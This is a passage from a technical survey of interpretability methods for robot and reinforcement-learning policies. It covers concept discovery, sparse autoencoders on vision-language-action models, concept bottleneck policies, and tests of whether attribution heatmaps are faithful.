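Researchers can also look for concepts inside a trained network and name them afterwards. A trained policy contains channels, neurons and directions that respond to particular things, so an engineer might notice a channel that responds to dark objects without having thought of darkness beforehand. Another approach is to choose the concepts before training and build a policy that selects actions using only those concepts.

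### One heatmap per channel

Layer-wise relevance propagation merges everything the network recognised into a single heatmap. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) computes a heatmap $R(x \mid c)$ for a single channel $c$, the output of one filter. At one layer of the backward pass, the method keeps the relevance that has reached channel $c$, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and propagates what remains back to the pixels.

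For a given image, each step of the backward pass multiplies relevance by fixed shares. The maps for all the channels in a layer therefore add up to the ordinary heatmap:

$$R_i(x) = \sum_c R_i(x \mid c).$$

Suppose a robot turns away from an orange box, and its network has one channel for orange and another for dark surfaces. Both channels' maps may highlight the box, but the orange map could total 0.2 and the dark-surface map 0.7. The ordinary heatmap shows only the sum of the maps, so a reader can't see this difference.

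Channels have no names, so researchers usually name a channel by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead look at the images in which the channel was most relevant to the output, because a very active channel may have little effect on the output. In one image classifier, the segments in which one channel mattered most for "dog" showed fur, so they named the channel "fur".

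The main example from Achtibat and colleagues is a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe. The channel maps showed that a dotted texture on the torso contributed most to the classification. The researchers acknowledge that names like "red spot" reflect their subjective reading of the example images.

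These results come from classifiers. With a robot policy, the example images would be video frames, and the ten most relevant might all come from the same second of one run. It would be safer to take each from a different run. In the braking car example, relevance propagation gave different maps for two wirings of the same policy. This method has the same weakness, because splitting a misleading map by channel doesn't correct it.

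### Splitting activations into parts

A concept may also involve several neurons at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for groups of neurons that become active together. It starts with a table $A$ of activations from one layer, with a row for each video frame and a column for each neuron, and approximates it as a product:

$$A \approx UV, \qquad U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0.$$

Each row of $V$ is a pattern of neurons, a candidate concept. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each pattern in one frame. The user chooses the number of patterns, and the algorithm minimises the squared difference between $A$ and $UV$.

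For example, suppose three neurons have the activations (2, 2, 0) in one frame, (0, 0, 3) in a second and (1, 1, 3) in a third. Weighted sums of the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduce all three frames' activations exactly, and the third frame contains one unit of the first pattern and three of the second. To name the first pattern, a person would look at the frames that contain the most of it. If the gripper is above a bowl in all of them, "above the bowl" is a reasonable guess.

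Because no number is negative, patterns cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. But the layer's activations must not be negative either, which rules out many transformer layers unless the user first transforms the values.

*CRAFT* (2023) used this factorisation to discover concepts in image models. It allows an image segment to contain several concepts, whereas an earlier method assigned each segment to a single cluster. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) applies concept discovery to reinforcement learning and combines it with distillation, in which a second policy learns to copy the first. Like the decision trees that copied the LunarLander agents, the second policy explains the original only to the extent that the two choose the same actions.

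### Logical formulas for neurons

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with simple yes-or-no concepts that a person has written down. A computer then combines them into a formula for each neuron:

1. Pass 10,000 states through the network and count a neuron as "on" whenever its activation is positive.
2. Combine the simple concepts with AND, OR and NOT into formulas of up to five terms, keeping the ten best candidates at each length.
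3. Score each formula by its Jaccard similarity to the neuron, which is the number of states where both are on divided by the number where at least one is.

The best formula becomes the neuron's name. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on reinforcement learning agents for LunarLander and for the card game Blackjack, in which a player tries to get close to 21 without exceeding it. The player can "hit" (take a card) or "stick" (stop). The Blackjack agent outputs the estimated return of each action, and the table shows some of its neurons.

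| Neuron | Best formula, in words | Jaccard similarity | Weight for "stick" | Weight for "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |

The weights make sense, since neuron 28 favours sticking on a high hand and neuron 13 favours hitting on a low one. A fifth neuron matched its best formula less closely. The formula scored 0.60, so in 40% of the states where the neuron or the formula was on, only one of them was.

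To test the names, Jiang and colleagues changed the state so that the formula became false. With a hand of 20, neuron 28 had an activation of 2.044 and the agent chose to stick. When they changed the hand to 14, the neuron turned off and the agent hit. They conclude that the formulas "genuinely capture" the network's logic, but this test can't show that, because changing the hand affects every neuron that depends on it and any sensible agent hits on 14.

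A more direct test would switch off neuron 28 while leaving the hand at 20. According to the published weights, the neuron adds 0.76 to the value of sticking and 0.32 to the value of hitting. Without it, the advantage of sticking would shrink by 0.44. Whether the agent would then hit depends on the other 63 neurons in the layer.

A LunarLander example shows how such formulas could be tested more strictly. Moving the lander from 0.27 right of centre to 0.24 left of centre turned neuron 5 off, and the agent switched from its left engine to its main engine. With the lander's other readings unchanged, the neuron's formula is false only between the centre and 0.25 left of it, so it predicts that the neuron turns on again further left. The simpler description "right of centre" predicts that the neuron stays off, so a test there would distinguish the two.

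### How sparse autoencoders work

A policy can keep track of more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes several of them, as Ahmed and colleagues explain. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

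TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, and does not change the policy. Other versions, such as the one *Llama Scope* (2024) describes as the basic design, have no fixed $k$ and instead penalise the total size of the values $z_j$.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and also twice the third. With $k = 1$, only the third direction reconstructs it exactly. If that direction is active whenever the gripper is about to close, it is a candidate for the concept "closing next", although neither neuron represents that concept alone.

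*RAVEL* (2024) points out that the dictionary features have no obvious meanings at first. Three 2026 studies of vision-language-action models assign meanings in different ways. All the policies in these studies learned from demonstrations, so the results may not apply to policies trained on rewards.

### Are most dictionary features memorised?

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) studies two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. π0.5 has a backbone that processes images and instructions, and an "action expert" that produces the motor commands. The activations came from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms.

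Researchers named the dictionary features by comparing each feature's activity with the video. One feature became active whenever the arm grasped or placed an object. People could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features.

A feature can be easy to interpret and still be very narrow. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many different episodes. They call it memorised if it responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. For each dataset, they labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The LIBERO classifier is

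$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The inputs are the number of times the feature turns on per active episode ($o$), the share of episodes in which it is active ($c$), its average peak strength ($a$) and the share of an episode for which it typically stays on ($\ell$).

| Policy and data | Dictionary features | General | Memorised |
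|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

Swann and colleagues see a "clear and definitive pattern" in which larger and more diverse datasets lead to more general features. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because DROID has its own classifier. A feature that is active in half of all episodes, turns on once in each of those for a fifth of its length, and peaks at 0.5 has a 23% chance of being general under the LIBERO classifier and a 53% chance under the DROID classifier. The same statistics count as memorised in one row and general in another. There is a reason to use separate classifiers, since being active in half of DROID's very varied episodes is stronger evidence that a feature is general. But the percentages then depend on the classifiers as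 well as the policies. The first two rows share a classifier but compare different policies.

The classifier also penalises features that respond once per episode. If a feature turns on briefly and only once in every LIBERO episode, the sum in the formula is about $-0.55 + 0.52a$, so the feature counts as general only if its peak $a$ exceeds about 1.05. That is probably uncommon, because the autoencoder scales every activation to length 1. One feature that seemed to signal task completion was active in over 99% of episodes but received a probability of only 0.58. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features for the beginning or end of an episode fit their categories poorly.

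They averaged the activations over all the tokens at each time step, which may also have inflated the memorised share. Most of these tokens represent patches of the camera images, so the average probably contains more information about the scene than about small details such as the gripper. LIBERO has only about 20 scenes, so a feature that responds to one of them would be active in roughly 5% of episodes and count as memorised, even if it didn't replay any demonstration.

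The study shows that many dictionary features are narrow, but "memorised" is a strong word for all of them. A comparison that used one classifier throughout gives better evidence for the effect of training. A training method designed to protect the backbone's general abilities gave a median probability of 0.206, compared with 0.179 to 0.190 for ordinary fine-tuning. The difference is small, and Swann and colleagues call for a more rigorous evaluation.

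### Steering and switching off features

Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by steering with it, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the robot runs. Swann and colleagues tried this in simulation with two general features, on three tasks each. Adding the feature for "aligned above the object" made the arm hover above the object without grasping it. Adding the feature for "carrying the object to its goal" made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal. These effects match the names well, but many other clearly named features had weak or unpredictable effects.

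In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid choosing features by hand. Their program finds the points where the path of the robot's hand bends and groups similar moments into events, such as a grasp or a release. It then ranks dictionary features by how closely the rises and falls in their activity coincide with those events.

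Before testing single features, they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses among discrete values for each movement, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and these mistakes accumulate during a run. In the same test, π0.5's success rate stayed at 95% or higher for every layer they tried. A reconstruction can therefore score almost perfectly on variance captured, the usual measure, and still omit information the policy needs.

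They then zeroed one feature at a time and kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. The table gives average success rates for the top-ranked features in one layer from each part.

| Part of the policy | No change | Features that change at events | Features most active over the task | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
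| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

Ranking by events clearly helped to find influential features in OpenVLA. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature ruined the run, which shows that the policy is sensitive to these features but gives little evidence of what they mean. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a feature harmed other tasks about as much as the tasks for which it was selected. Jin and colleagues conclude that many of the features contribute to movements that different tasks share, but acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

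Success rates can also fail to show an effect. Amplifying one action-expert feature by half made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and the arm succeeded in all 30 trials. That feature came from the random sample, so the ranking had not picked it out.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 autoencoders on five vision-language-action models and found features for 79 concepts. To find a feature for "bowl", for instance, they compare its activity in tasks with and without bowls:

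$$\text{score}_j = d_j \times \text{freq}_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the difference in average activity, measured in standard deviations, and $\text{freq}_j$ is how often the feature is among the $k$ active ones. The concept is named in advance, but the comparison may find something else that distinguishes the tasks. Grant and colleagues point out that objects and their locations vary together in the training data, so a "bowl" feature may actually represent a place on the table.

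Depending on the model, removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task. Grant and colleagues suggest that several features represent the same concept, so the others compensate when one is removed. Alternatively, some of the features may be mislabeled or may not affect the action. Removing all the features for a concept together would help distinguish these explanations.

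The experiments by Grant and colleagues also show that averaging tokens can remove information that the policy needs. When they replaced π0.5's activations with reconstructions, the success rate was 81% with separate tokens and 3% with averaged ones. This does not directly contradict Swann and colleagues, who mainly interpreted the backbone's averaged activations, whereas Grant and colleagues averaged the tokens for upcoming actions.

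To test whether the policy π0.5 represents objects or places, Grant and colleagues recorded its activations during one task and inserted them while the robot attempted another. The policy then followed the first task's movements in 99.6% of the cases that were not close to a tie. On a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the robot still reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates.

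This experiment is not enough to support that conclusion. It overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. By that point, even a policy with a perfect concept of "bowl" must have converted it into a movement towards a particular place, so inserting those activations is close to replaying the recorded movement. It would be more informative to insert activations into earlier layers and check whether the arm adjusts to the bowl's new position.

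A policy can also represent information without using it. In each of the five models, a linear classifier could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy. But when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

### Policies that must act through concepts

All of these methods look for concepts in a policy that was free to use anything. A concept bottleneck policy has two parts. The first estimates the values of named concepts from the state, and the second chooses an action from those values alone. If the second part is linear, its output is

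$$f = b + \sum_i w_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the value of a concept and $w_i$ its weight. The contribution of each concept is then exactly $w_i c_i$, so no attribution method is necessary. For example, a policy might calculate its score for closing the gripper as

$$f = -2 + 3 \times \text{near} + 1 \times \text{aligned}.$$

If the gripper is near the bowl and aligned with it, both values are 1 and the score is 2. Being near contributes 3, being aligned contributes 1, and the constant contributes −2.

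These contributions still depend on a baseline, because a value of zero stands for the concept being absent. We can write the same policy with the concept "far", which is 1 minus "near":

$$f = 1 - 3 \times \text{far} + 1 \times \text{aligned}.$$

The score is still 2, but the distance to the bowl now contributes nothing because "far" is 0. Both explanations are exact, so a reader needs to know how the concepts are coded to interpret them. The contributions are exact only for the score. If a softmax turns the scores of several actions into probabilities, a concept's effect on the probability of closing also depends on the other actions' scores.

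Such policies can still perform well. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use several bottlenecks in a row, so that later concepts can describe relations between objects. They report that their agents performed about as well as ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents. They also found that ordinary agents had learned a shortcut in the game Pong, which was easy to correct through the concepts.

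ConceptTree, a 2026 framework for robot manipulation, replaces the linear layer with a decision tree. The tree selects the robot's next skill through a series of checks on concepts in the camera images. A user can follow the path through the tree and correct a concept without retraining. ConceptTree did better than other concept-based methods on real manipulation tasks, especially long ones. But the tree shows only why the robot chose a skill such as grasping, not why the grasp then failed.

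### Choosing the concepts and paying for them

A policy with too few concepts cannot distinguish situations that require different actions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) illustrates this with four positions in a ring. The agent earns 1 per step in positions 1 and 3 and nothing in positions 2 and 4, and it can stay or move to a neighbour. It needs only the concept "even position", because it should stay in odd positions and move from even ones. With only the concept "divisible by 3", positions 1, 2 and 4 look the same. The agent has to move to avoid getting stuck in 2 or 4, so it also leaves position 1, where it should stay. Its average return falls from 9.5 to 9.1.

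Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection, uses the expected returns $Q$ of an existing policy to measure how costly it would be to confuse two states:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

It then chooses up to $k$ concepts that minimise the sum of $D$ over all pairs of states that the concepts cannot distinguish. Raman and colleagues prove that if the largest remaining $D$ is $\epsilon$, the best policy with these concepts loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in expected return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, which is too loose to be much use in practice. Their proof that the selected concepts minimise $\epsilon$ relies on a constraint that their experiments leave out.

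The experiments are more convincing than the guarantee. Each policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a quarter of the available concepts. When the concept values were always correct, the method beat random selection and two simpler rules in four of five environments. It earned 159% more reward than the best alternative in the pole-balancing task CartPole, but only 5% more in the game Boxing, and it did poorly in Pong.

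Good selection could not make up for too few concepts or inaccurate ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reward in CartPole reached at most 38 with two concepts, 43 when concept values were 85% accurate, and 77 with three concepts at 95% accuracy. In Pong and in a simulation of blood glucose control, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal results.

The first part of the policy also needs labelled examples to learn the concepts. These are easy to get from a simulator, which already records the position of every object. For a real robot, labelling three concepts in 5,000 video frames would take 15,000 judgements, unless other sensors can supply the labels. Selection reduces this work only partly, because the method needs every candidate's value in the sampled states before it can choose. Pong had 228 candidates, a quarter of which is 57.

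Fewer concepts also make the policy easier to inspect. Raman and colleagues' policies are not linear (in CartPole, the second part is a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons), so multiplying weights by concept values would not explain them. But three yes-or-no concepts have only eight possible combinations, so the whole policy would fit in a table with eight rows. With 57 concepts such a table is impossible, and a user would need attribution methods again, though the inputs would have names.

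### Wrong values and hidden information

The formula $w_i c_i$ is exact only for the second part of the policy. If the first part outputs "near" when the gripper is 10 centimetres from the bowl, the explanation correctly attributes the gripper's closing to "near". It does not show why the estimate was wrong, and the image network that produced the estimate is as hard to inspect as any other. Errors also accumulate across concepts. If three concepts are each 85% accurate and their errors are independent, all three are correct in only 61% of states.

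A person can correct wrong concept values while the policy runs. Raman and colleagues simulated this by correcting a random half of the concepts in deliberately undertrained policies. After the correction, policies using the concepts they had selected earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in the navigation task MiniGrid, but only 0.5% more in Boxing.

Concept values can also carry information that their names don't mention. Suppose "near" can take any value between 0 and 1, and the first part of the policy reports 0.9 when the bowl is on the left and 1.0 when it is on the right. The second part calculates the sideways movement as

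$$f = 10 \times \text{near} - 9.5.$$

The result is −0.5 (left) in the first case and +0.5 (right) in the second. The exact explanation attributes 9 or 10 units to being near the bowl, but the arm's direction depends on which side the bowl is on, which is not a listed concept. Training can produce such a code if reward shapes both parts of the policy together, because information about the side helps the arm succeed.

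Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would reveal the problem, since the arm would then always move right. Raman and colleagues use yes-or-no concepts throughout, which leaves much less room for hidden information. Some can still get through if the errors follow a pattern. For example, the first part might wrongly predict an obstacle whenever the bowl is on the left, and the second part could learn to use that. Hidden information also makes corrections risky. An operator who sees that the gripper is clearly near the bowl and changes 0.9 to 1 would send the arm the wrong way.

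## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful to the policy

In a linear concept policy, anyone can check a concept's contribution to an action by multiplying its weight by its value. This check isn't possible for ordinary policies, where different attribution methods often give different heatmaps for the same action, and looking at the maps does not show which one matches the network's computation.

### Faithful, plausible and stable maps

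A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the policy computes. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the map looks to a person. A faithful map can look wrong. For example, *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) describes a network trained to find fractures in X-rays that appears to rely on the plaster cast instead, so a faithful map of that network would highlight the cast. An unfaithful map can also look right, as when it highlights the bowl but the robot arm is guided by a reflection next to it.

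A heatmap method is stable if it produces nearly identical maps for nearly identical inputs. A method can easily be stable without being faithful, for example by marking the centre of every image. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual stability measures mostly don't account for whether the network's output has also changed. If a tiny shift in the image switches the gripper command from "open" to "close", a faithful map may have to change a lot.

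Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, since several methods can miss the same thing, as in the braking car example. Even a faithful map can mislead people, so *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested interpretations of the maps rather than the maps themselves.

### Randomising the weights

Everything a policy has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are destroyed can't be explaining what the policy learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

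1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map for the same input again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by the rank correlation of the pixel scores.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave substantially different maps for trained and random image classifiers, so both methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

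For integrated gradients with the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but when absolute values were used, the outline of a bird remained visible after several more layers were randomized. Many published heatmaps show absolute values, so a viewer could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the heatmaps with those of normally trained networks. One could shuffle the recorded actions in the same way for an imitation policy, but not for a policy trained on reward, which has no labels.

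Newer methods can still fail the weight test. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that heatmaps from Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, had correlations of 1.000 and 0.920 with their original maps after the network could no longer classify at all.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows why methods should not be ranked by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomised. Pure noise gets a nearly perfect score, because two random maps are uncorrelated, whereas a faithful map should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain tabletop, no choice of weights above them can make the tabletop affect the output, so the map should assign it zero both before and after randomisation. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance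 propagation did badly under randomisation, but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred image regions and measured the output.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on this task. Weight randomisation is best treated as a minimum requirement, like the test of whether a concept vector beats random vectors.

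Beylier and colleagues get a related check with almost no extra work. They compute maps for their reinforcement learning agents on the same fixed set of inputs throughout training, so a shift in relevance from one object to another must come from the weights and not from the edges in the picture.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests whether the highlighted inputs affect the output, which weight randomisation does not show. The version published with *RISE* (2018), an attribution method for images, sets pixels to zero in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step until the image is black. The score is the area under the curve of output against pixels removed. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area is small.

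Suppose a policy closes the gripper with probability 0.9, and the image has three regions: the bowl, the gripper and a reflection. Ranking A puts them in that order and ranking B reverses it.

| Regions removed | Probability under ranking A | Probability under ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Averaging neighbouring values gives the area of each strip, and dividing by the number of strips normalises the total:

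$$\text{A: } \frac{0.65 + 0.35 + 0.25}{3} \approx 0.42, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.85 + 0.65 + 0.35}{3} \approx 0.62.$$

Ranking A is better. Both curves end at 0.2, so the whole difference comes from the order.

Insertion starts from the blank image and restores regions from the top of the ranking down, so a larger area is better. Under ranking A, the first region restored is the bowl. Two deletions under ranking B leave the same image, so the probability is 0.5. It then rises to 0.8 and 0.9, for an area of 0.62. With the same replacement value, inserting along a ranking always passes through the same images as deleting along its reverse. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher area means a better map. Published deletion scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing the order of removal.

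Deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results for the same map. Deleting one of the car's two redundant obstacle sensors changes nothing, but restoring one to a blank input brings back all the braking. Nielsen and colleagues note that the two tests have produced contradictory results for image classifiers. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do well in deletion and spread-out maps in insertion. Reporting both results alongside those of a random ranking is more informative than reporting either alone.

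Continuous control needs a different curve, because any single motor command in a continuous range has a probability of zero. Beechey and colleagues suggest explaining the policy's average command instead, and a deletion curve could track how far that command moves from its original value. Opposing effects can then cancel, as with the parked car and the cyclist on either side of the robot. Removing the car shifts the steering command by 0.3 and removing the cyclist shifts it back, so the curve ends where it started even though both objects affected the command.

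*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies removal tests to reinforcement learning agents in six games, including a commercial basketball game with 520 state features. The tests replace the top-ranked features with a fixed value such as zero and measure how often the agent still picks the same action, then do the same for the lowest-ranked features. But as with joint angles, zero can be a real value. In LunarLander, setting the position to zero makes the lander appear to be at the centre instead of hiding where it is.

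### States the policy never saw

The usual objection to deletion is that removing part of an input creates one unlike anything in training. If the policy stops closing the gripper when a black patch covers the bowl, the cause may be the missing view of the bowl or the unfamiliar patch.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, and a classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, its accuracy was 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so most of the first drop occurred because the original classifier hadn't been trained on images like these.

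ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) tests a pixel ranking by removing the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, training a new network from scratch, and measuring its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are removed.

The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

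Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better on photographs than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average or compare many noisy gradients, did much better.

Besides taking computing time, retraining produces a different network from the one the map explains. In the earlier gripper example, two touch sensors always agree and the policy reads only the left one, so a correct map gives the left sensor all the credit. If we remove that sensor and retrain, the new policy learns to use the right one and lifts just as well, which makes the correct map appear worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and suggest removing inputs in stages and looking for a sudden drop in performance. In this example, though, the drop comes only when both sensors are gone, whichever one the map ranked higher.

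A map can also score well on ROAR because of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased half of each bird photograph at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they erased scattered pixels and 28% when they erased one solid rectangle, though neither choice used any information about a network. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network either, but when they blurred maps from real attribution methods, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. A fair comparison should at least include random maps blurred to the same degree.

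Retraining is harder still for policies. An engineer can edit an imitation policy's demonstrations and refit it, but a new reinforcement learning agent would need masked observations throughout training and would soon visit states that the old agent never reached. Its return would reflect both the missing inputs and a different learning history.

The other remedy is to keep the policy and make the removal of pixels look more natural. Englebert and colleagues use blurring, but acknowledge that the results can still differ from natural images. ROAD fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation, which estimates them from their neighbours and adds a little noise. This makes the removed area less visible, but Song and colleagues found that blurring the heatmaps improved the ROAD score too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

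Even a perfect infill can give a robot policy an input unlike any in its training data. A photorealistic table without a bowl is still new to a policy trained only on tables with bowls. The infill also has to match the policy's other inputs, not just the surrounding pixels. If it erases the gripper from the camera image, for example, the image conflicts with the joint readings, which still show the gripper's position.

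Englebert and colleagues conclude that visual assessment remains the "golden standard" for comparing maps. That seems the wrong lesson to draw from flawed measurements, because it means judging a map's faithfulness by how plausible it looks. Their own X-ray example shows how a person could reject the more faithful map.

### Tasks with known answers

These difficulties would matter less if researchers knew which inputs a network used. They don't for most policies, but they can build tasks in which the answer is known. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) describes SMERF, a set of synthetic image tasks that control what a classifier must use. In one task, the classifier uses two boxes elsewhere in the image to identify a letter. A person would expect the heatmap to highlight the letter, so a test based on that expectation would penalise a map that correctly highlighted the boxes.

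Such tasks are good at exposing false credit, because a map is wrong if it highlights an input that never affects the output. They are less helpful for deciding how to divide credit among the inputs that do matter. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the function is $x_1x_2$, and integrated gradients split the credit equally or give it all to one input, depending on the baseline.

Kim and Park estimate Shapley values from random orderings of the inputs, and they checked these estimates on a small simulated game for which they could also compute the exact values. With 128 orderings, the mean absolute error stayed below 0.03 and the rank correlation above 0.89. This supports the sampling method, but it can't show that replacing a camera image with an average image is a good way to remove that input in a real task.

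### The first benchmark on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) made what they believed was the first computational comparison of this kind for deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action, on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played two of the games well and two badly.

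Huber and colleagues compared five ways of perturbing the image. Occlusion covers small squares, Greydanus and colleagues' method blurs small circles, and SARFA isolates the effect on the chosen action. RISE applies many random masks and averages the results. LIME divides the image into patches, removes random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the outputs. To make the comparison fair, they tried 4,918 parameter settings.

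In the weight test, randomizing the output layer changed the blur method's maps little. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of the squared change in all outputs, made the maps depend much more on that layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the original score mixes all the actions.

For insertion, they started with a fully hidden image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, repeating this for 1,000 states per game. They hid the pixels with either black or random colours. They measured either the Q-value or the advantage, which is the amount by which an action's Q-value exceeds the value of the state. The table shows the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better.

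| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random colours | Advantage, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blurred circles | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, best of three versions | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

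Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and occlusion or RISE for explaining the value of the state. The first recommendation fits the black-pixel results in three of the four games. The second is less well supported, because versions of LIME beat occlusion on the black Q-value test in Breakout and Space Invaders. When the team measured the advantage with random colours, random maps beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

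The scores also varied widely between states. Occlusion's score of 3.08, for example, had a standard deviation of 3.2. Today the benchmark is most useful for showing how much the ranking of methods depends on the test.

### Tests that resemble the method

Occlusion with black squares did best when the test also used black. When Huber and colleagues switched the squares to grey, its Q-value score in Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 on the test with random colours, probably because random colours average out to grey. Its score on the test with black fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below that of a random map. The agent was the same throughout, but each map showed how sensitive it was to one kind of disturbance, and did well when the test applied a similar one.

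One response is to test each map with replacements that its method did not use, and to trust a ranking only if it holds under several of them. No method met that standard in Huber and colleagues' results.

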